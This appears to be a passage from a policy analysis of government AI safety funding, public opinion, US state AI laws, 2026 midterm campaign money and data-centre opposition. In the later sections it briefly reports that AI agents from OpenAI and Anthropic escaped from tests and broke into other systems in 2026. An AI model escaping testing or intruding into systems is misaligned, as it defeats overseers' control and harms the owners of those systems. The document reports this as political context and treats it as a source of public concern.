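| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 24 April | Britain gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies |
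| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a statement that AI could cause human extinction |
| 18 June | Britain appoints a chair for the taskforce and points it towards safety research |
| 20 June | President Joe Biden meets researchers and critics of the industry in San Francisco |
| 21 July | Seven American companies promise the White House that they will test models before release |
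| 30 October | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park, and both countries announce institutes |

Public opinion on AI shifted during the same months. *Lost in Translation* cites global Ipsos surveys in which the share of people who expected AI to affect their lives dramatically within three to five years rose from 60 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2023. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52 per cent in August 2023. These surveys are too far apart to show whether opinion changed before or after any particular decision in the spring. They also measure expectations and worry, not salience.

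The British taskforce came too early to be a response to the open letters. It first appeared in an update to the country's security and foreign policy. Digital Policy Alert's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* dates that update to 13 March, nine days before the letter calling for a pause. In December 2022 the AI Council, a group of outside advisers to the government, had already asked the science minister for a plan to secure an advantage in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

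IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* reported the funding alongside the open letter and fears for civilisation. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave mainly economic reasons for the funding. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. In the announcement, safety mattered largely because people would not adopt AI they did not trust. In a forum post the next day, *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) also took economic growth to be the main motive.

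### How a growth budget became a safety budget

Eight weeks later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that the taskforce, with the same £100 million, would now concentrate on safety research in the months before a global summit. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay in the Financial Times in April urging governments to slow the race towards "God-like AI". BusinessCloud reported that by September the taskforce had postponed its two other jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and building British capability. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, those jobs stayed in the science department.

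The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to Sunak's meeting with the three company heads on 24 May 2023. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and said the pace was "surprising even to them". The meeting could explain why the taskforce's purpose changed, but not the taskforce itself, which was already ten weeks old, or the £100 million, which was a month old. According to The National (2023), the joint statement after the meeting listed risks including "existential threats". The April announcement had contained nothing so alarming.

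Researchers have at least as good a claim to credit. In April the AI Council had called for a national capability to assess foundation models before deployment, which is close to what the institute became. The council also wanted that body to encourage adoption and build up private companies, so ministers took only part of its advice. According to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the taskforce's advisory board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both open letters, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

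The experts are hard to separate from the firms because they were often the same people. The three executives who met Sunak signed the extinction statement six days later. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. The taskforce had no power over the companies, which gave it early access to their models voluntarily. Ministers had decided in March against a new AI law for the time being, so the companies got a public testing body without a regulator. This suited the industry, although Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the US Senate in May that he favoured licences for powerful models.

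There is little sign that voters prompted the change. The Conservatives were far behind in the polls in 2023, but not because of AI, and Labour was not attacking them over it. The April announcement presented public opinion as something to manage, saying the cabinet had agreed that it was vital to keep public confidence in AI. American officials had similarly worried about losing public acceptance a few years earlier. ChatGPT's fame probably helped indirectly, since a prime minister is more likely to make time for the heads of companies everybody is talking about. But the technical progress behind ChatGPT might have led to the same meeting even if the product had stayed obscure.

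The Bletchley summit was Sunak's idea and was largely for governments, companies and researchers. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Just before the summit opened, more than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and individuals complained in an open letter that it had shut out the workers and communities AI would affect most. These groups cared and organised, but they lacked the access that the companies had.

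### The American order and the $10 million institute

Biden's executive order required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it told dozens of agencies to write guidelines, hire specialists or study particular risks. An executive order cannot give an agency a new budget, so the US AI Safety Institute, which Harris announced in London during the Bletchley summit, began without money of its own. Congress provided up to $10 million the following March. The institute sat inside NIST, the federal standards agency, which had little power to compel anyone.

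The timing is more consistent with a response to public opinion in the United States than in Britain, because American concern had clearly risen by August. But the administration was already working on AI. It had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and NIST was finishing a guide to managing AI risks that Congress had requested in the 2020 act. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the Associated Press a more personal explanation, saying that the president had seen faked images of himself and his dog and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. Biden could have been alarmed by the same things as voters without fearing that he would lose their votes.

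The small sum is also evidence against the idea that voters pressed Congress to act. Ten times as much for the institute would still have been a tiny share of the federal budget, and worried voters might have expected Congress to spend it. Legislators seem to have treated the funding as a routine item in NIST's budget.

### The institutes after the summit

Political interest in safety faded after Bletchley. When governments met in Paris in February 2025, leaders mostly talked about investment, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration. Three days after the meeting, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the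 institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The AI Security Institute's technical work changed less than its new name suggested. It still lists research on whether models behave as their makers intend, whether people can control them and how far they can manipulate users. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had judged too dangerous to release publicly.

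British funding continued after the summit and after the government that started it lost office. Labour won the July 2024 election and soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it kept the institute. In June 2025 ministers committed £240 million to the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, which is £60–80 million a year depending on whether it is spread over four years or three. In July 2026 the institute moved into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

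The funding also survived in the United States, but the institute fared much worse. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI was to be the industry's main contact in government, look for demonstrable risks such as help with cyber-attacks and weapons, and assess foreign models. It was also to take on some of the work of a trade representative by opposing foreign rules that burdened American firms.

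ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 2026, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, the same amount Congress first provided. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the head of NIST would fill in. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics feared that political staff would soften the findings, though others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing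 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because it had adopted Trump's preferred term for AI.

Hardly anyone in Washington argued publicly that $10 million was enough. The administration asked Congress to cut NIST by $325 million in 2026, but a House panel raised its budget instead, MeriTalk reported. In January, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a hearing that the centre could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). In April, 26 advocacy groups, companies and universities asked for an increase, and OpenAI also wanted one. A draft bill in June proposed $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), but tied it to a disputed plan to override state AI laws. Later that month, a House committee approved a separate bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House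 Science*, 2026). Congress might still not provide the authorised money, as happened with the NSF after 2022.

Attention came back in the second half of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other systems. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact and did not say how his administration would check on them. Britain added £120 million for its institute in October. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to the pressure that followed the incidents. Public worry may have helped the British institute get more money, but similar worry in the United States had not raised the American budget by November.

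Support inside government explains more of the difference. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, has also been the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute gives Britain access to American models that the country could not otherwise demand, which appeals to ministers whatever voters think. The American centre had three leaders in four months and belonged to an agency that the White House repeatedly tried to cut.

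The British October package also shows how the meaning of "safety" has shifted. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported a total of around £600 million. The items listed under security in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) add up to £415 million, of which the institute gets less than a third. The rest pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, medical countermeasures against germs, and AI tools to find weaknesses in computer networks. This spending may well reduce harm from AI, but some of it also pays for AI tools. The item the Treasury tied most directly to workers' worries, a study of how AI will change jobs, gets £10 million a year.

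### Safety money and development money

The British institute's annual budget is eight or nine times the American institute's. The New York Times compared £360 million over several years for the British institute with $10 million for a single year for the American one, which makes the gap look nearly fifty to one.

Comparing government spending on AI safety with spending on AI development requires some arbitrary choices. In Britain, the £240 million for safety can be compared with the rest of the £2 billion that ministers gave their AI Opportunities Action Plan in 2025. The development total could also include the £1.6 billion that, according to UKPOL, the national research funder has set aside for AI from 2026 to 2030, though the two sums may overlap. For the United States, the development figure is the $3.3 billion of non-defence AI research in 2025. A more generous safety figure would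 count NIST's whole AI programme, which is $55 million including the centre's share. Canada announced C$50 million for a safety institute in 2024 as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI.

| Country and count | Safety | Development | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, action plan only | £240 million | £1.76 billion | 1 to 7 |
| Britain, with the research funder | £240 million | £3.36 billion | 1 to 14 |
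| Canada, 2024 package | C$50 million | C$2.35 billion | 1 to 47 |
| United States, all NIST AI work | $55 million | about $3.3 billion | 1 to 60 |
| United States, the centre only | $10 million | $3.3 billion | 1 to 330 |

These figures all leave out military spending and some research grants. A £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which a minister described to the House of Lords in June 2026, would widen the British ratio further. Accounting for the British institute's priority access to computers that the table lists as development money would narrow it. In July 2026 the White House also promised $5 billion for using AI in science, while overall research funding was due to fall (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

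Grants to outside researchers are smaller. The British institute's first Challenge Fund offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems follow people's goals, was distributing up to £27 million by March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament. A group of funders pays for it, so not all of that is public money. In early 2023 the American NSF opened a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, partly funded by private philanthropy. Planning for it must have begun before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

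Testing a model costs far less than building a supercomputer, so a low ratio doesn't prove neglect. Survey respondents who put safety ahead of innovation also aren't asked how they would divide a budget. Still, it is hard to believe that a public with those priorities would choose the American figures. Nobody has had to defend those figures to voters, and in Congress the centre's advocates mostly asked for sums that no one else was paying attention to.

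### Three consultations and what changed

Governments also asked the public about AI, though not about safety budgets. *Lost in Translation*, by Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examined an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI, an American request for comments on models whose weights anyone can download, and a Colombian plan for adopting AI ethically. The NSF helped fund the research.

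| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June – 4 August 2023 | 20 February – 27 March 2024 | 29 January – 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| From individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| From firms | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| From universities and research bodies | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Documented result | A temporary expert group | None | None |

The Australian percentages cover the 447 submissions the government published. Colombia's figures are hard to compare with the others because its form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor writing for herself would count under academia.

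George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) reports that most submissions came from academics, firms and policy insiders. That is true of Colombia and roughly true of Australia, but three-quarters of the American comments came from individuals, a third of them anonymous. Some gave their occupation, such as artist or systems engineer. They were still unusually interested people. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 parts, and did little to publicise them beyond speeches in Washington and an official notice.

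Colombia published its draft plan two days before the consultation opened and the final version six days after it closed. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments and used them to refine the text, but the final plan kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked. Australia did more, holding several round tables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants, and explaining in January 2024 what people had said and what it would do. It also set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards, which operated until September 2024. Public anger may have raised turnout, because the consultation overlapped with an official report on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

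It is unclear whether the comments influenced the American agency's report. Aaronson and Moreno found no account of how they had done so. But the report advised against restricting downloadable models for the time being, and the anonymous commenters had strongly favoured open systems. Officials may have taken the comments into account without saying so, or they may already have agreed with them.

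A defender of these governments could reply that consultations exist to gather expertise, and that ministers would learn far more about public opinion from a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people than from 326 volunteers. On this view, officials should weigh the arguments and ignore the number of responses. A low turnout is then no failure, because one engineer who spots a mistake in a draft may be more useful than a thousand people repeating a slogan.

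This answers the complaint about numbers well. It does not excuse Colombia, where experts had eight days to comment on a nearly finished plan in what the government had called a citizens' consultation. It also leaves the problem that many people who understand AI work for the companies that sell it. A consultation can hardly correct for that if few other people hear about the consultation. In Australia, the main documented result of consulting the public was that more experts were consulted. The country opened its own AI security centre in 2026, after Leung visited from London to meet its leaders.

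## US fights over state AI laws and the 2026 elections

By late 2026 about two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but Congress had passed no safety rules for AI developers. California and New York had, and the White House and much of the industry were trying to override state laws. For most of this period few voters treated AI as a priority. The dispute is therefore a good test of what a large majority can achieve when most of its members are not pressing for action.

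### What Americans wanted and what they put first

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October report from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more, as did 62 per cent of frequent AI users.

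Few respondents picked AI when pollsters made them choose between issues. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts in May, 1 per cent named AI as the issue Congress should make its top priority. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the November elections, and 6 per cent included AI or data centres.

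| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes |
| Navigator Research, October | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| Navigator Research, October | Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? | 21% included AI |
| Navigator Research, May | Which issue should be Congress's top priority? | 1% AI |
| Navigator Research, May | First and second choices combined | 2% AI |
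| Punchbowl News, congressional staff | Which three issues will matter most to voters? | 6% included AI or data centres |

Much of the gap arises because only the questions about priorities make people weigh AI against the cost of living. The number of issues people can pick also matters. The May survey listed 23 issues. If people picked one at random from a list that long, each issue would get about 4 per cent. If they picked five, each would get about 22 per cent, which is roughly what AI got in October.

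The wording does not explain everything, because AI's share also rose when Navigator repeated the same five-issue question, from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. AI became more important to voters in the months after the AI agents' escapes from tests. By early October it was level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61 per cent) and jobs (44 per cent). Another firm, Blue Rose Research, had found that AI gained more importance among voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

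The congressional staff were guessing what voters cared about, and their guesses may affect policy more than what voters actually cared about. Legislators respond to the losses they expect, and few of their advisers expected anyone to lose a seat over AI.

### Why Congress has not done what Graham's scale predicts

On Graham's scale, which is drawn from nuclear arms control, public support of 60 to 69 per cent prevails even against powerful agencies. Sixty-six per cent of people want more regulation of AI and 64 per cent think it is moving too fast, so both figures are in that range. If the scale applied to AI, developers would probably face federal rules by now.

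Low salience, which the scale does not measure, is one likely reason they do not. In mid-September 2026, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of human extinction, several Republican senators said that AI regulation had not come up in any depth at their party's policy lunch. A majority of Republican voters wanted more regulation, but their senators evidently considered other issues more urgent.

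President Donald Trump also opposed new rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he called the danger from AI a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium on development would give China the advantage. Johnson could strongly influence which bills the House voted on, and Trump could veto whatever passed. In Graham's example of a 60 per cent majority prevailing, President Eisenhower sided with the majority and overruled his own agencies. The nuclear freeze, like the AI rules, faced a determined president, and it failed despite having over 70 per cent support.

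It is also unclear what kind of regulation the 66 per cent want. "More regulation" is as vague as the "careful management" that Americans favoured in 2018, and might mean protecting children from chatbots, licensing laboratories or stopping development. When Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts, 33 per cent a new federal agency and 21 per cent AI companies. Members of Congress were also divided. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that they had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, but that none had enough support to pass.

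Trump's opposition and the lack of an agreed bill might have stopped a law even if voters had cared more. But if they had, Trump and Johnson would have taken a greater risk by dismissing the subject, and supporters of rival bills might have compromised. AI rose in the polls too late in the session to test this.

### An experiment with petitions

Politicians could try to turn this kind of opinion into pressure by talking about AI more. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa et al., 2026) tested whether that would work. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 about AI and automation, mainly their effects on jobs.

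The researchers randomly chose about 3,300 people to read no political message. The others read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Respondents then answered policy questions and said whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. At the end they could follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

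Among people who had read no message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition. Across the whole sample about 43 per cent said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did. The messages had these effects, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing:

| Message | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern | Said they would sign a petition |
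|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle, "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential", is true of only two of the messages. The pessimistic message, which is the closest to what campaigners for stronger rules would say, did not significantly change willingness to sign, but it did persuade more people that the government should act. So a politician who warns about AI could win agreement without getting anyone to do more about it.

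When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they found that even the differences in policy views between those who had read different messages had disappeared.

Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have avoided the issue. The messages tended to weaken people's existing views, and the balanced petition got 52 per cent of the actual signatures, so a party gains little by taking an extreme position. They also point out that if 3 per cent of Americans signed a petition, it would have millions of signatures. That estimate is generous, because the survey participants were paid to answer questions about the subject before they were shown a petition, and most people would not be.

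The experiment has limited bearing on 2026. It tested one short text by an unknown politician, and repeated advertising or a real accident might have a different effect. The text was also about jobs, while much of the later alarm was about cyber-attacks and loss of control.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed the first major American bill on the dangers of advanced AI in August 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks, take reasonable care to prevent them, and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

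Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it was too broad and could stifle innovation.

Public opinion gave Newsom little guidance because the polls disagreed. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that between 59 and 70 per cent of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, described it differently and found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. People who have hardly heard of a bill depend on the pollster's description of it, so neither result is strong evidence of what voters would have done after a veto. Newsom suffered no obvious political damage.

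The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred people in Hollywood had asked him to sign the bill. He vetoed it, but twelve days earlier he had signed two narrower bills the union wanted, which restricted the use of digital copies of performers.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. This kind of federal override is called preemption. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

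Supporters had managed to hide the ban from voters, but the people it would affect noticed it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who did not want Washington to take away their powers. Child-safety groups and musicians also objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, where music is a major industry, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and artists' rights, but then abandoned it, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

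Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. The vote had looked close a few days earlier. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban's supporters knew they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Pressure from organised groups explains this vote better than pressure from ordinary voters. Most Americans had heard little about the ban on state AI laws, though polls found more people against it than for it. Those polls may still have helped defeat it, because a senator who voted to keep the ban would have had to defend stopping states from protecting children, and couldn't have cited public support. The Senate approved the nuclear test ban treaty in 1963 under similar conditions, though far more people were paying attention. Quiet politics, in Culpepper's sense, usually favours business, but here state officials were as well organised as the companies and had better access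 to Republican senators.

### The laws that passed

After his veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and Wiener used their advice in a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which no longer required a shutdown capability.

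New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and sharply reduced the fines. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI Act in May 2026. The new version mainly requires companies to give people notice, and removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group.

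All three governors were Democrats in states where stricter AI laws were probably popular, but all three accepted weaker ones. They had reasons, such as California's dependence on the industry for tax revenue and the lawsuits Colorado was facing from the federal government and Elon Musk's company xAI. Still, the pattern fits the redirection answer. Majorities wanted rules and got them, but governors, experts and companies decided what the rules required while few voters were following the details.

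Child-safety groups had a similarly mixed record. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, after parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. The same day he vetoed a stricter bill that the campaign group Common Sense Media sponsored.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more safety bills. Under SB 813 a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. LaCasse notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither bill requires the "kill switch" that SB 1047 contained. Legislators introduced both bills in 2025, so the alarm of summer 2026 cannot have prompted them, although it may have made them easier to sign.

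### Preemption without a vote in Congress

In November 2025, within five months of losing the Senate vote, Republican leaders were circulating new language to block state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which had included the AI research act in 2020, but dropped that plan in early December.

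On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order needed no votes in Congress, so the coalition that had won in July could not stop it by persuading senators. But a president cannot cancel a state law by himself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC made this argument against every federal attempt that followed.

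In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Colorado changed its law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits, so the legal threat alone may have prompted the change.

The White House had less success in Utah, where it pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused and made the AI industry's money a theme of his campaign for the state Senate. He won his primary in June, which Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cited as a sign that challenging the industry was not "politically toxic". However, one state race cannot show that voters chose him because he challenged the industry.

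Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a federal bill that would require large developers to publish safety plans and block state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some Democrats also disliked blocking state laws.

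In September the pressure on Congress came mostly from inside the industry. Senators Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a safety bill, largely because of the Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to people who knew about the talks. OpenAI was asking members of Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. Senators may also have worried about voters, but they could have had both of these reasons to act without hearing from constituents.

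### Campaign money and the Manhattan primary

The companies also tried to influence who would write the rules. Much of their money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a strategy of punishing legislators who promote state rules. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which favors stronger safeguards.

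Leading the Future borrowed its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC helped elect more than 50 candidates in 2024, according to GZERO Media. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Estimates of the spending in his support range from about $15 million, counting only Public First, to $19 million, counting all groups that favour AI safety.

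Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. Voters who wanted stronger AI rules could therefore choose either man, so the result is weak evidence of how many such voters there were.

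The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Calvin was not a neutral observer, and Public First's millions of dollars could explain Bores's rise just as well.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought the money was really meant to influence other politicians. He thought Leading the Future wanted legislators to fear proposing rules without the industry's consent, while Public First wanted them to expect help if they proposed such rules. Such a threat can work when voters are indifferent, because a legislator with little to gain from an AI bill may drop it to avoid an $8 million attack.

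### The November results

The industry became more cautious after June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, but that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

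Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by then, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, listed the results of the competitive races, including these:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
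| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for the Republican, in his primary | Democrat won |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against the Republican | Democrat won |
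| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for the Republican, in his primary | Republican won |

Stan puts the South Carolina figure at $4.8 million. Whichever figure is right, party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Public First backed losing Republicans as well as winning Democrats, and Republicans also lost seats where no AI group was involved. A large swing to the Democrats would have produced nearly the same results even if nobody had mentioned AI.

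The $250 million in White's headline also overstates the AI industry's defeat. About $170 million of it came from cryptocurrency groups, including more than $64 million in one Ohio race. AI groups spent only about $7 million of the money White lists for the nine competitive races that the two industries lost.

The industry's victories are no better as evidence. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups give small sums to near-certain winners and then advertise their success rate. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

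In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in some important races. There is less evidence that views on rules for AI developers affected how people voted. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign.

### The position in December 2026

No federal law overrides the states' AI laws, and California's and New York's remain law. The executive order, the White House's proposals and the Federal Trade Commission's draft statement are still the main federal attempts to weaken state AI laws. The new Congress meets in January.

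The election has already changed the negotiations. On 19 November Trahan proposed what she calls "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and override only state laws that protect people less. The earlier version would have barred states from adding new obligations for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's party will soon control the House, so she no longer needs to offer Republicans as much. Most of the voters who gave her that advantage were probably voting about the cost of living.

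The bill keeps an exception for state laws that protect minors. Blackburn's 2025 compromise had one too, and Trump told his advisers in his executive order to exempt child-safety laws from the national standard they would propose. Even the strongest opponents of state regulation have not wanted to be seen fighting parents. Blackburn's draft also had an exception for artists, but laws about performers' likenesses have played a smaller part in the dispute since then.

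Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict, and Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Smith expects state laws to keep differing, although a federal standard has become more likely. Supporters of a minimum standard would also have to settle who decides whether a state's law is more protective than the federal one.

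## Data centres: local opposition to the buildings AI runs on

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. Few Americans pressed for rules on AI developers, but many went to council meetings to oppose data centres. Their views on regulating the two were almost the same. In a University of Southern California survey in October 2026, 78 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 76 per cent said the same about AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The comparison is useful because preferences were similar while public attention differed, though it is imperfect because a town can refuse a data centre but not an AI model.

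### Why data centres draw crowds

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and that opposition has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup began asking in 2001. When asked why, half of the data centre opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic, a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills, and fewer mentioned AI itself.

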